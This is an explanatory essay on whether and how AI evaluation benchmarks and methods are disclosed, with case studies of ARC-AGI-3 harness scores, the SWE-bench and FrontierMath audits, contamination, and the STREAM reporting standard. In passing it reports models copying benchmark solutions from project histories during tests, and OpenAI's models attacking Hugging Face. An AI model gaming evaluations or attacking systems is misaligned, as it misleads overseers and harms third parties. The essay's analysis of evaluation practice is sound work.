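# Public disclosure of AI evaluation benchmarks and methods

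## What an AI evaluation consists of, and why publish it

An AI evaluation consists of a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, the method of the test, and an interpretation of the result. AI developers, government institutes and independent researchers all run evaluations. Some measure useful skills, such as programming or mathematics. Others test whether a model could be dangerous, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Many use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that people can compare models.

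Developers and governments rely partly on these tests when they decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Outsiders often see only part of a test. A developer may publish a score but not the questions, or describe the questions but not how it set up the model. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy, but it is also worrying, because a company that writes the test, grades it and announces the score has considerable freedom to shape the result.

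### The parts of an evaluation

An AI evaluation can test, for example, whether a model can attack computer systems. In early September 2026, the developer OpenAI confirmed that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, met the "Critical" cyber threshold in the company's safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given level. According to Vellum, a software company that summarised the announcement, the threshold means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. An evaluation that leads to such a finding has eight parts.

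1. The risk in question. Here it is that someone uses the model to break into systems whose owners had good reason to think them secure.
2. The test items, which are the individual tasks. An item might consist of a program with a flaw somewhere in it and an instruction to write code that takes advantage of the flaw.
3. The harness, which is the software around the model during the test. It fixes which tools the model can use, what carries over from one step to the next, what prompts the model receives, and how much time or text it may spend.
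4. Elicitation, meaning the effort that testers make to draw out the model's best performance. They can allow many attempts, reword the instructions, or use a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests. Testers who make little effort will find a weaker model, and in a safety test a weaker model looks like a safer one.
5. The scoring rule. A computer may check the answer, a human expert may mark it, or a second AI model may act as judge.
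6. The threshold, which is the result at which a developer or government says that a model needs more safeguards or review. OpenAI's Critical threshold is a description in words, so someone also has to settle which results, on which tests, would satisfy it.
7. The result, usually a percentage. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry ministry, asks evaluators to report the uncertainty as well: a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval running from 74% to 89%.
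8. The decision. A developer can release the model, delay it, add safeguards or restrict who may use it. OpenAI delayed parts of its development work, according to Vellum, and restarted a large training run only after it had hardened its infrastructure. That hardening also followed an incident in July in which OpenAI's models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, so the cyber threshold was not the only thing behind the delay.

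An evaluator can publish some of these parts and withhold others. ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation that runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, publishes its testing software, the settings for each model and replays of individual runs, but withholds the test items it uses for its official scores. OpenAI published the result of its internal benchmark for hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods as fact, but little about the method. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told the journalist Emily Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, that the document accompanying Astra held "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. An outsider can do much more with what ARC Prize publishes than with a hallucination rate alone.

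A developer normally describes its tests in a model report, which OpenAI calls a system card. The older name is model card. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the form in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted every trained model to come with a short document that stated its intended uses, how its makers had tested it, and how well it performed in different conditions and for different groups of people. They were largely concerned with software that worked well on average but badly for some groups, as face-analysis systems had. Developers of large language models adopted the form and later used it to report on dangerous capabilities too. But it began as a proposal, and no rule required developers to fill in every field.

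### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, the newest of ARC Prize's benchmarks, is an unusually clear example of how much an evaluation's method can matter. It consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to find out by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning. It tests how well a system learns something unfamiliar. It is not a safety test, and developers do not use it to decide whether to release a model.

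When OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with a "Standard" harness and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" harness on the same unpublished set of games.

The two harnesses differ in how much of its earlier reasoning the model can use. Astra reasons before it makes a move, and the testers do not see this reasoning. With the Standard harness, a minimal interface that ARC Prize gives every developer's model, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the private reasoning from one request to the next. When the record grows too long, the software condenses it, a step called compaction, and the model continues from the condensed version. OpenAI designed these features for its own models.

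OpenAI had argued for the second arrangement some weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes an experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games under those conditions. With its reasoning retained and compaction switched on, it scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much text.

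For Astra, ARC Prize ran each harness at six reasoning effort levels, which set how much the model thinks before it acts, and published the score and cost each time.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost to nearest $1,000, Standard | Cost to nearest $1,000, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
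| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The choice of harness affected the score more than any change to the reasoning setting. Oddly, Astra scored lower at low effort than at none. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run rather than an average, so a reader cannot tell whether that dip reflects the model's ability or chance variation in one run.

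Neither figure is the true one. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare developers' models on equal terms, and to measure the model rather than the ingenuity of the people who built software around it. There is some evidence for the second concern. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game it had a hand-made harness for and 0% on an unfamiliar one. But the Provider Adapter supplies general memory features, not a hand-made aid of that sort, and OpenAI argues for using them because they are switched on in its own products, ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex. Someone who wants to know how Astra will perform in those products should probably look at the higher figure.

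If these were scores on a test of the ability to attack computer systems, and the threshold for extra safeguards were 80%, the model would fall well below the threshold with one harness and well above it with the other. A developer could truthfully report either result, and anyone who saw only the score would have no basis for objecting.

The scoring rule needs the same care. ARC Prize reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, while OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public ones. Both can be right, because a person who finishes a game but takes too many actions loses marks. A benchmark's name also doesn't settle which version someone ran. Vellum's copy of OpenAI's figures lists Sol at 78.5% on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench. Forlini found that OpenAI first listed the same model at 5.5% on its internal version of the benchmark.

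A widely repeated comparison wrongly set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, though the two scores came from different harnesses. The technology site TNW made this error in its launch coverage and later corrected it in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. With both models on the Standard harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a large jump. Anyone could make the correction because ARC Prize had labelled both runs.

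### What accountability requires

People who want developers to publish their tests usually appeal to accountability, a word that can mean almost anything good about an institution. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens's 2007 article on European government, defines it more narrowly and usefully as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, court, auditor, professional body or journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may face good or bad consequences. These can be fines or just bad press, and the forum need not impose them itself. An audit office that exposes waste, for example, often has to leave the remedy to parliament. But Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, since otherwise the actor is only providing information.

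Bovens's article deals with public bodies, whereas an AI developer is a private company, so the element of obligation is harder to find. Bovens does allow for obligations that an actor takes on voluntarily, and a safety framework might count as one if someone outside the company can hold the company to it.

The launch of Astra shows how far an informal version of this can go. Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that several scores had changed during one afternoon. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and later back to 4.2%. Sol's score on the internal ExploitBench rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. A rival model from Anthropic lost almost ten points on a mathematics benchmark and then regained about half of them, while two Anthropic scores on a health benchmark went up. In response to Forlini's questions, OpenAI said that scores vary by a few points with the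 exact model version and set-up, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate. It added that it was looking into restoring the 5.5%, because the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. Vincent Sunn Chen, an engineer at Snorkel AI, found such late changes unsurprising but wanted companies to state what they had altered. The episode had a forum, questions and answers, and a consequence in the form of some embarrassment, but OpenAI had no duty to take part. Forlini could make the comparison only because the Internet Archive happened to have kept the earlier copies.

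The argument for publication generalises from cases like this one. It runs as follows.

1. A developer justifies a release by claiming that the model met a standard: the test result fell below the threshold, or the developer added the safeguards that the threshold calls for.
2. To judge that claim, a forum has to compare what happened with the standard.
3. A forum that cannot see the standard cannot make the comparison. It cannot tell whether the model met the standard, whether the developer moved it after seeing the result, or whether the developer applied it to this model as strictly as to the last.
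4. Without a judgement there is no accountability in Bovens's sense. So the forum must be able to see the standard.

A standard here has to specify the harness, the elicitation and the scoring rule as well as the threshold. The two Astra scores show why a pass mark of 80% is not a standard without them.

When an evaluator publishes its rules, outsiders can see where its practice differs from them and ask why. For example, ARC Prize's testing policy caps spending at $10,000 for a single run on the unpublished games. All twelve Astra runs cost more than that, the most expensive almost five times as much, and neither the policy nor the article on Astra explains the discrepancy. The explanation may be mundane, such as a rule that nobody had updated.

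A forum could run its own tests and judge the model by those instead of by the developer's standard. This would be valuable, and perhaps better evidence about the danger. But a forum that wants to hold the developer to its promises also needs to know whether the developer kept to its own policy, which these tests would not show.

The argument shows at most that disclosure is necessary, and there are good grounds for thinking that it isn't enough. In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticise the idea that people can govern an algorithm once they can look inside it. They argue that disclosure changes nothing where nobody has the power to act on what is revealed, and that it may then breed cynicism. An organisation can also hide an important fact among many trivial ones. And disclosure to the public tends to leave reading and interpretation to individuals who have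 neither the time nor the training. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that rules about AI training data often fall short of their aims.

Most of this does not weaken the argument. Ananny and Crawford show that a forum needs power, time and skill as well as information. This is consistent with Bovens, who treats transparency as only a prerequisite of accountability. Ananny and Crawford go further in that they would rather examine an algorithm together with the people and institutions around it than look at its inner workings. A published evaluation is close to what they ask people to examine, because it records how an institution reached a decision and does not show a model's inner workings.

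### Reasons to withhold, and disclosure to a few

Those who keep parts of an evaluation back usually give one of four reasons.

- Test validity: once test items are public they can find their way into the training data of later models, a problem known as contamination, and a high score may then reflect memory and not ability.
- Information hazard: a true detail, such as a correct answer in a test about biological weapons, may help someone do harm.
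- National security: a government's test may give away what the state knows about an adversary's weaknesses or its own.
- Trade secrets: a developer may lose an advantage if competitors learn how it builds or tests its models.

The second reason, fear of misuse, is much older than computers. Ananny and Crawford recall that Leonardo da Vinci refused to publish the details of his submarine designs because he feared people would use them to commit murder at the bottom of the sea.

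None of the four reasons justifies withholding a whole evaluation. Fear of contamination, for example, is a reason to hide the items but not the threshold or the number of questions. ISED's guide makes roughly this distinction. It treats openness as the default and asks evaluators to publish a test's purpose and method, the model's version and settings, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest. Where the items themselves are dangerous, it says evaluators should describe how they built and checked the dataset, perhaps with harmless invented examples.

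The guide also varies disclosure by audience. The public would get enough to understand a result, governments and oversight bodies could receive sensitive material under controls, and the developer might need everything, including the weaknesses the testers found. This suggests a way to resolve the conflict. The argument for publication requires the forum to see the standard, but the forum need not be the public, since Bovens also counts auditors and inspectors as forums. A regulator that read the whole test in confidence, questioned the developer and could block a release would satisfy his definition better than a large public readership that could do nothing about a model report.

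However, the public would then have to take the regulator's word, and somebody would still have to be able to judge the regulator. A confidential reviewer may also see less than its title suggests. ARC Prize's independent academic panel, for example, reviews the foundation's methods and policy but not every individual result. Whether disclosure to a few can replace disclosure to everyone therefore depends on how much of the test the reviewer sees, whether it may disagree publicly, and who must act if it does.

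## An open coding benchmark and a private mathematics benchmark

SWE-bench and FrontierMath are among the best-known benchmarks for AI models. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software, and anyone can download its items. FrontierMath tests whether a model can solve very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research institute that runs it, has published twelve of its 338 problems. Outside Epoch, only OpenAI, which paid for the work, has access to a large share of the rest. In the first half of 2026, reviewers found serious faults in both benchmarks, which makes it possible to compare how much an outsider could have learned about each.

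Developers use coding results in safety decisions, although neither benchmark is a safety test. When OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified, an edited version of the coding benchmark, it linked the work to its safety framework because a bad test could lead the company to underestimate or overestimate a model in an important risk category.

### How a SWE-bench item works

Maintainers of open-source software usually record its faults as "issues" on the website GitHub. Someone then submits a fix, often with new automated tests. SWE-bench, released in 2023, contains issues and fixes of this kind from 12 projects written in the programming language Python.

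For each item, the model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and must change the code to remove the fault. The testing software then runs two sets of checks that the model has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass unless the change has broken something else. The model gets credit only if every check passes.

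The checks are the weak point because a programmer wrote them to confirm one particular fix, so a model can repair the fault in a different way and still fail. OpenAI knew about this problem in 2024 and had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench items, with three engineers per item. It kept the 500 that seemed fair as SWE-bench Verified.

### OpenAI's audits

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the top score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark, and published its answer in February in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

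OpenAI picked 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team verified any fault they reported. They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the problems.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the checks required a detail that the issue never mentions. One item, for example, asks for an improvement to a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. Its checks require a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the checks covered work that the issue doesn't describe. One item from a mathematics library describes a single missing root in a calculation, but the programmer's original fix dealt with three issues and the checks cover all three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

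The 59.4% figure represents 82 of the 138 audited problems, or 16.4% of the full set of 500. OpenAI deliberately chose problems that a good model kept failing, so the rate can't be extended to the whole benchmark. The total could be higher than 82, because the audit left out the other 362 problems. Since o3 could solve them, few are likely to have impossible checks, but some may have checks that are too lenient.

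If no model could pass a flawed problem, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Live in the Future, a website that follows AI progress, lists a score of 87.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. That is 438 of the 500 problems, so the model must have passed at least 20 of the 82 flawed ones. It may have guessed what the checks required, since programmers tend to name things in predictable ways, or it may have memorized the original fix. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. Those problems make up 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the rise in the top score over the previous six months.

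OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a review of the 731 tasks in Pro's public part. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. OpenAI's software agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious task and together judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%.

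Many of the faults were familiar, such as overly strict checks. But the engineers also thought that the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks was checks so thin that an incomplete fix could pass. Strict checks lower a score and thin checks raise it, so the total does not show the net effect. The top score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means passing 587 of the 731 tasks, but only 531 are sound even on the lower count of faults, so the leading model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks.

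OpenAI conducted both audits, and it is hardly a disinterested auditor. It competes on these benchmarks, created one of them, chose the problems for the first audit based on its own model's failures, and used its own agents in the second. But both findings reflect badly on the company. The first audit shows that its reviewers had let through 82 bad problems, and the second shows that it had recommended other developers use a benchmark with an even higher rate of known faults. The items are also public, so anyone who can read Python can check the examples OpenAI names.

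### How contamination happens, and how to detect it

OpenAI's other complaint about SWE-bench Verified was contamination, which usually happens in the following way.

1. Test items or their answers appear somewhere public, such as a code repository, a research paper or a forum.
2. A developer copies large parts of the internet to build its training data, and its filters miss the items.
3. Training adjusts the model so that it predicts this text better. The model may become able to recite an answer, or it may retain only a useful fragment.
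4. During the test the model draws on what it has retained and gets an item right that it could not have worked out.
5. The score goes up, though the model would do no better than before on new tasks.

SWE-bench draws on public projects whose code, discussions and release notes were already online before the benchmark existed. Any developer's crawler could therefore have collected the fixes, even if nobody had published the list of benchmark items.

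Remembering even a fragment of a solution can be enough to help a model pass. In one item, the hidden checks require a setting called `edit_only` that the issue does not explicitly request. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the software had gained a setting with this name in about version 4.1, and took that into account. This is hardly cheating, since a programmer who knew the later versions might do the same, but the item no longer measures whether the model can work out the fix. Models can also find answers during a test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories.

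Searching the training data would be the most direct way to detect contamination, but normally only the developer can do that. OpenAI instead tried to elicit memorized material from a version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For each problem, it gave GPT-5 all the details, including the fix and the checks, and 15 turns to draw out what the tested model had memorized. A judge model rated how much specific information the tested model revealed. For the strongest cases, a second judge confirmed that GPT-5 had not given too much away in its questions. All three models reproduced parts of some problems. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini recited details of the description and the fix when given only the problem's identifier.

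This is strong evidence that these models had seen these particular problems, but much weaker evidence of how far the contamination went, because OpenAI printed examples without an overall rate. A model may also have learned from the text without reciting it, or might recite a fix it could have written anyway. OpenAI says models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but gives no figures for this either.

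Testers can also compare a model's scores on old and new items. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite GPT-4, which solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming contest site and none of ten recent ones. A gap that large is hard to explain by chance, although the recent problems could have been harder. Testers can also write new items that resemble the public ones as closely as possible and see whether scores drop, but these items too may be harder without the writers noticing.

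The flawed SWE-bench problems also serve, by accident, as a test for contamination. Requiring a function name that the problem never mentions is unfair to an honest solver, but passing such a check is some evidence that a model has seen the original code. The model could also have guessed the name, so the evidence is persuasive only when there are many such cases.

Keeping items private makes contamination less likely but does not rule it out. To test a commercial model, an evaluator normally has to send every question to the developer's computers, where the developer could log it. Truong and colleagues regard this as an important difference from school exams, because pupils forget most of what was on an exam. A private test is therefore most trustworthy the first time it is run on a developer's models, and less so with each repetition. To guard against a smaller leak, Epoch AI makes visitors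 to its website solve a puzzle before they can read the records of its test runs, so that automated crawlers do not copy them into training data.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Mathematicians write FrontierMath's problems specially for the benchmark, so the solutions are not in any public archive. A typical problem would take a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest would take days. The model submits a short program that returns a number, a formula or another definite mathematical object, and software compares the result with the correct answer. Epoch had its contributors sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to email one another about the problems or use popular online services for writing mathematics and running code.

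Despite this care, OpenAI has most of the problems and answers. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, and it has the solutions to all but 50 of them. Epoch can test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs written permission from OpenAI, whose own models are tested, to show the questions and answers to anyone else, including academics who want to inspect them.

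The public learned about this in stages. Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming its funder. On 20 December OpenAI presented its model o3, which scored slightly over 25% on the benchmark. Models such as GPT-4 had scored less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). A new version of Epoch's paper, issued the same day, thanked OpenAI for its support. Neither organization mentioned that OpenAI had the math problems. In January 2025 one of Epoch's contractors complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many contributors had not known about the connection.

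Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply to the post. He wrote that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing who funded the work and who had the data, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. A mathematician who wrote some of the problems asked how anyone would check that OpenAI had kept its word, and there was no good answer.

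Even a company that keeps such a promise can gain from having the test. It can run the test on many small experimental models and keep whichever changes raise the score. This fits the company's methods to the benchmark even though no answers enter the training data. OpenAI staff denied doing this with o3 or training it on the problems. The denial may well be true, but nobody outside the company could confirm it.

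The 50 problems with unseen solutions were meant to serve as a held-out test, one kept back so that nobody can train a model on it. Besiroglu wrote as though this set already existed, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said Epoch was still developing it. According to The Decoder, Glazer believed OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run the held-out test. Epoch had therefore not independently verified o3's result when it was making headlines.

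The held-out set also gives less protection than its name suggests. OpenAI has the questions and could pay mathematicians to answer them. The set has only 50 problems, so if a model scores 25%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 12 points on either side. Comparing that score with the model's score on the other 250 problems would expose a developer who had trained heavily on their answers, but could easily miss one who had gained only a few points.

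### Who could have found the errors

The first corrections to FrontierMath affected only a few problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch found faults affecting two problems in Tier 4, the hardest group. In one case the fault was in the grading software, and several OpenAI models had in fact answered correctly. In May, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems.

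The final count was higher, at 147 of the original 350 problems (42%). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the corrected set of 12 June 2026, for which Epoch repaired 135 problems and removed 12. Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43, and Epoch repaired 12 of those that remained.

When the official answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem gets no credit, so the earlier scores were probably too low. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post on a consultancy's blog, says that the correction raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly the same. The errors did little harm to people who used FrontierMath only to compare models, but misled those who used it to judge how capable the models had become.

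| | SWE-bench Verified | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|
| Items the public can read | All 500 | 12 of 338 |
| Who has the reference answers | Anyone | Epoch AI, and OpenAI for many problems |
| Known faults | At least 82 of 500, after a review of 138 | 147 of the original 350, after a review of the whole set |
| Time from release to published findings | August 2024 to February 2026 | November 2024 to June 2026 |

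OpenAI took 18 months to publish its audit of the open benchmark, and Epoch took 19 months to correct the private one. Openness alone did not produce a quick and thorough audit. One reason is the labor required. OpenAI needed at least six engineers for each of 138 problems, and three engineers per problem had already missed these faults in 2024. Another reason is that better review tools became available only recently. Epoch used AI in its review, as OpenAI did for SWE-bench Pro, and OpenAI says that checks on this scale were until recently too expensive or impractical.

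Still, the two benchmarks differed in who could have found their errors. Any programmer could have checked a SWE-bench item at any time, and some did audit samples of SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. With FrontierMath, only Epoch, the mathematicians it had engaged, and OpenAI could have found errors. OpenAI was also the only developer that could compare its models' answers with the official ones and notice when an official answer was wrong. Its competitors received only a score, so they had nothing specific to dispute.

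Even after the correction, readers can verify OpenAI's verdict on a SWE-bench item by running the checks themselves, but they can still examine only twelve FrontierMath problems and have to trust Epoch about whether errors remain in the other 326.

### Private content and public design

Truong and colleagues propose a compromise between open and private benchmarks. They divide a benchmark into content and design. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching a model's output to the key, and the method of combining the marks into a total. The design is what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does. They want to keep the content private so that nobody can train on it, and publish the design so that people can judge whether the score means what its publisher claims.

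Truong and colleagues take the SAT, the American college entrance test, as their model. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. They also draw on economic theory about rewards, including a case in which a principal hides how much weight each task carries, so workers have to spread their effort across tasks. This can work better than any open scheme if the workers dislike risk and know their own strengths better than the principal does. AI developers may not dislike risk in the relevant sense, and Truong and colleagues acknowledge that such results depend on the assumptions.

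Truong and colleagues' division faces two established objections. Advocates of full openness say that any hidden part invites bias and favours those with special access, and that benchmark makers should deal with contamination by continually adding new items. Advocates of full secrecy reply that today's models can memorise almost anything, so a score that reflects real ability matters more than being able to reproduce it. Truong and colleagues think their division gives each side most of what it wants.

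However, Truong and colleagues wrongly list scoring rules and thresholds among the things to hide, since a forum cannot judge a release decision without them. They are also not quite consistent, because elsewhere they call for the disclosure of scoring methods. They do not clearly say whether to disclose the harness, though the choice of harness changed Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by more than thirty points.

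Truong and colleagues base their main argument for hiding the scoring on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models and a public formula turns the votes into a ranking. Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of its Llama 4 model there and published only the best result. They conclude that the ranking formula and the reporting rules should be kept private along with the content. But Meta could have done the same under a secret formula, as long as it could see the results and choose which to publish. Requiring the site to publish every version's result would have been a better remedy.

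Keeping SWE-bench's content private, as proposed, would have done little against contamination, because the fixes and the checks programmers submitted with them were already on the internet. It would have hidden which ones the benchmark used, but it would also have prevented outsiders from finding that the checks were wrong. The public design looked reasonable, and someone who read only that a model must repair a real fault and pass a set of checks would have had no reason to suspect that some checks required a function name nobody had mentioned.

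FrontierMath is fairly close to what Truong and colleagues recommend. Epoch publishes the prompt, the limit of a million tokens (the pieces into which models divide text), the tools the model can use and the code for running the test, but keeps most of the questions private. It even publishes its scoring rule, which seems to have done no harm. Yet the public design did not show that 42% of the problems contained errors or that one developer had most of the answers. Wrong answers are defects in the content, so readers cannot find them in the design. Truong and colleagues define design and content in a way that covers neither ownership nor access, although they do warn about conflicts of interest.

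The division is sound but incomplete. Evaluators should also state who paid for a private test, who owns it and who has seen which parts. Someone independent should read the content, because cryptographic methods can confirm that an evaluator has not altered a question but cannot confirm that its answer is right.

An evaluator could also publish a small random sample of the items. If 42% of a benchmark's problems are faulty, the chance that ten randomly chosen ones are all sound is less than half of one per cent. Outside experts who checked such a sample properly would almost certainly have discovered that FrontierMath had a problem, though not exactly how large it was. Epoch did publish ten problems from Tiers 1 to 3 and two from Tier 4, and corrected one public problem in January 2026, but published examples are of little use for estimating an error rate unless the evaluator draws them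 at random. The cost would be modest. A commenter on the LessWrong post, citing an Epoch job advertisement, put the fee at between $300 and $1,000 per problem, so replacing ten would cost at most $10,000 before review.

### Which benchmarks developers choose to report

A sound benchmark helps outsiders only if developers report it consistently, and they mostly do not. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected all 231 benchmarks that 11 leading developers mentioned when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 appeared with only one model. Even the most common benchmark, a mathematics competition, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

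Developers also disagreed about what the benchmarks measured. The LiveCodeBench paper, for example, describes the benchmark as a test of programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it did so. Others listed it under reasoning or the ability to act as an agent. xAI moved it from coding to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Thirty-six of the 231 benchmarks came wholly or partly from a developer that then used them on its own models.

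Baack and colleagues also argue that criticism has little effect on a benchmark's popularity. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of expert knowledge. More than 60% of the year's mentions of that test came afterwards. Companies therefore kept advertising their scores after a public and specific report of errors. This does not quite prove that criticism has little effect, because five months of the year remained, the test was new, and developers might have adopted it even faster without the criticism. SWE-bench Verified was the seventh most popular benchmark in the study, and fourth among models that developers keep closed. The data end before OpenAI's audit, so they cannot show whether the audit had more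 effect.

Baack and colleagues studied launch announcements and left out model reports because they were interested in what companies tell the general public. None of the 231 benchmarks they found dealt with bias, harm or safety. Developers usually put results on those topics in the model report, which fewer people read.

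## Chemical and biological risk tests in developers' reports

Developers that test whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon normally publish the results in the model report. The main fear is that a model could give a person with little training laboratory advice that otherwise takes years to acquire. Developers published such results voluntarily before California and the European Union required any reporting, and they differ considerably in what they disclose.

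Developers use two main kinds of test besides benchmarks. In red-teaming, experts try to get dangerous help out of the model. In an uplift study, some participants attempt a task with the model's help and others without it, and the testers compare the two groups. Benchmarks are common in model reports, and researchers have written a detailed standard for reporting them.

### The purpose of STREAM

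McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out the standard, "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports" (STREAM), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They thought model reports looked like scientific papers but lacked the detail that makes a paper credible. Developers left out basic facts about method, relied on private tests with little documentation, or changed a public test without explaining how. They cite companies in other industries that misled the public about safety. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about Vioxx for five years. They also think a checklist is useful because developers' staff often test models and write up the results in a hurry.

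The three lead authors started from an earlier checklist by their colleague Luca Righetti. Each extended it separately, and then they merged their drafts. They asked 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies for comments, and changed or dropped criteria that the experts thought too sensitive. Five people tested a nearly final version on two recent model reports.

STREAM covers only how well a developer reports a test, so a developer could get top marks for fully describing a useless one. McCaslin and colleagues accept this because a reader with a full description could see that the test was useless. They also insist that everything be in one document, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that are in the benchmark designers' paper but not in the model report.

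### What the developer has to report

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups.

1. Threat relevance. The developer describes who might misuse the model, by what route and with what help from it, and which scores would show that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability. It also prints an example question with an answer and says whether the example is typical.
2. Test construction and scoring. The developer gives the number of questions and the answer format, and says who wrote the answer key and how anyone checked it. If people marked the answers, it gives their qualifications and how often they agreed. If an AI model did the marking, it names the model and says whether anyone compared its marks with an expert's.
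3. Elicitation. The developer identifies the version it tested, the safeguards that were active, and what it did to draw out the best performance. This includes the prompts, tools, number of attempts, limits on time or text, and any extra training.
4. Performance. The developer reports the average or best score, the margin of error, the number of runs, and any results under different conditions.
5. Baseline. The developer says how many people took the test, how it found them, what they were qualified in, how long they had, what they could look up and what they stood to gain from doing well. If nobody took it, the developer explains why and offers another point of comparison.
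6. Interpretation. The developer states its conclusion, the evidence for it, and the results that would have changed it. It also says whether it had put those results on record beforehand, how long its staff had to study the findings before release, and whether they disagreed. Finally, it predicts how soon a model might reach the next threshold.

The first group depends on the difference between ruling an ability in and ruling it out. If a multiple-choice test is much easier than real laboratory work, a model that does badly on it probably can't guide anyone through that work, so a low score is strong evidence of safety. A high score is much weaker evidence that the model can provide such guidance, and mainly means the developer needs a harder test.

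Mistakes in the third and fifth groups bias results in opposite directions. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Experts who are badly paid or short of time do poorly, which lowers the human baseline and makes the model look more dangerous. A reader who knows only whether the model scored above or below the experts can't correct for either mistake.

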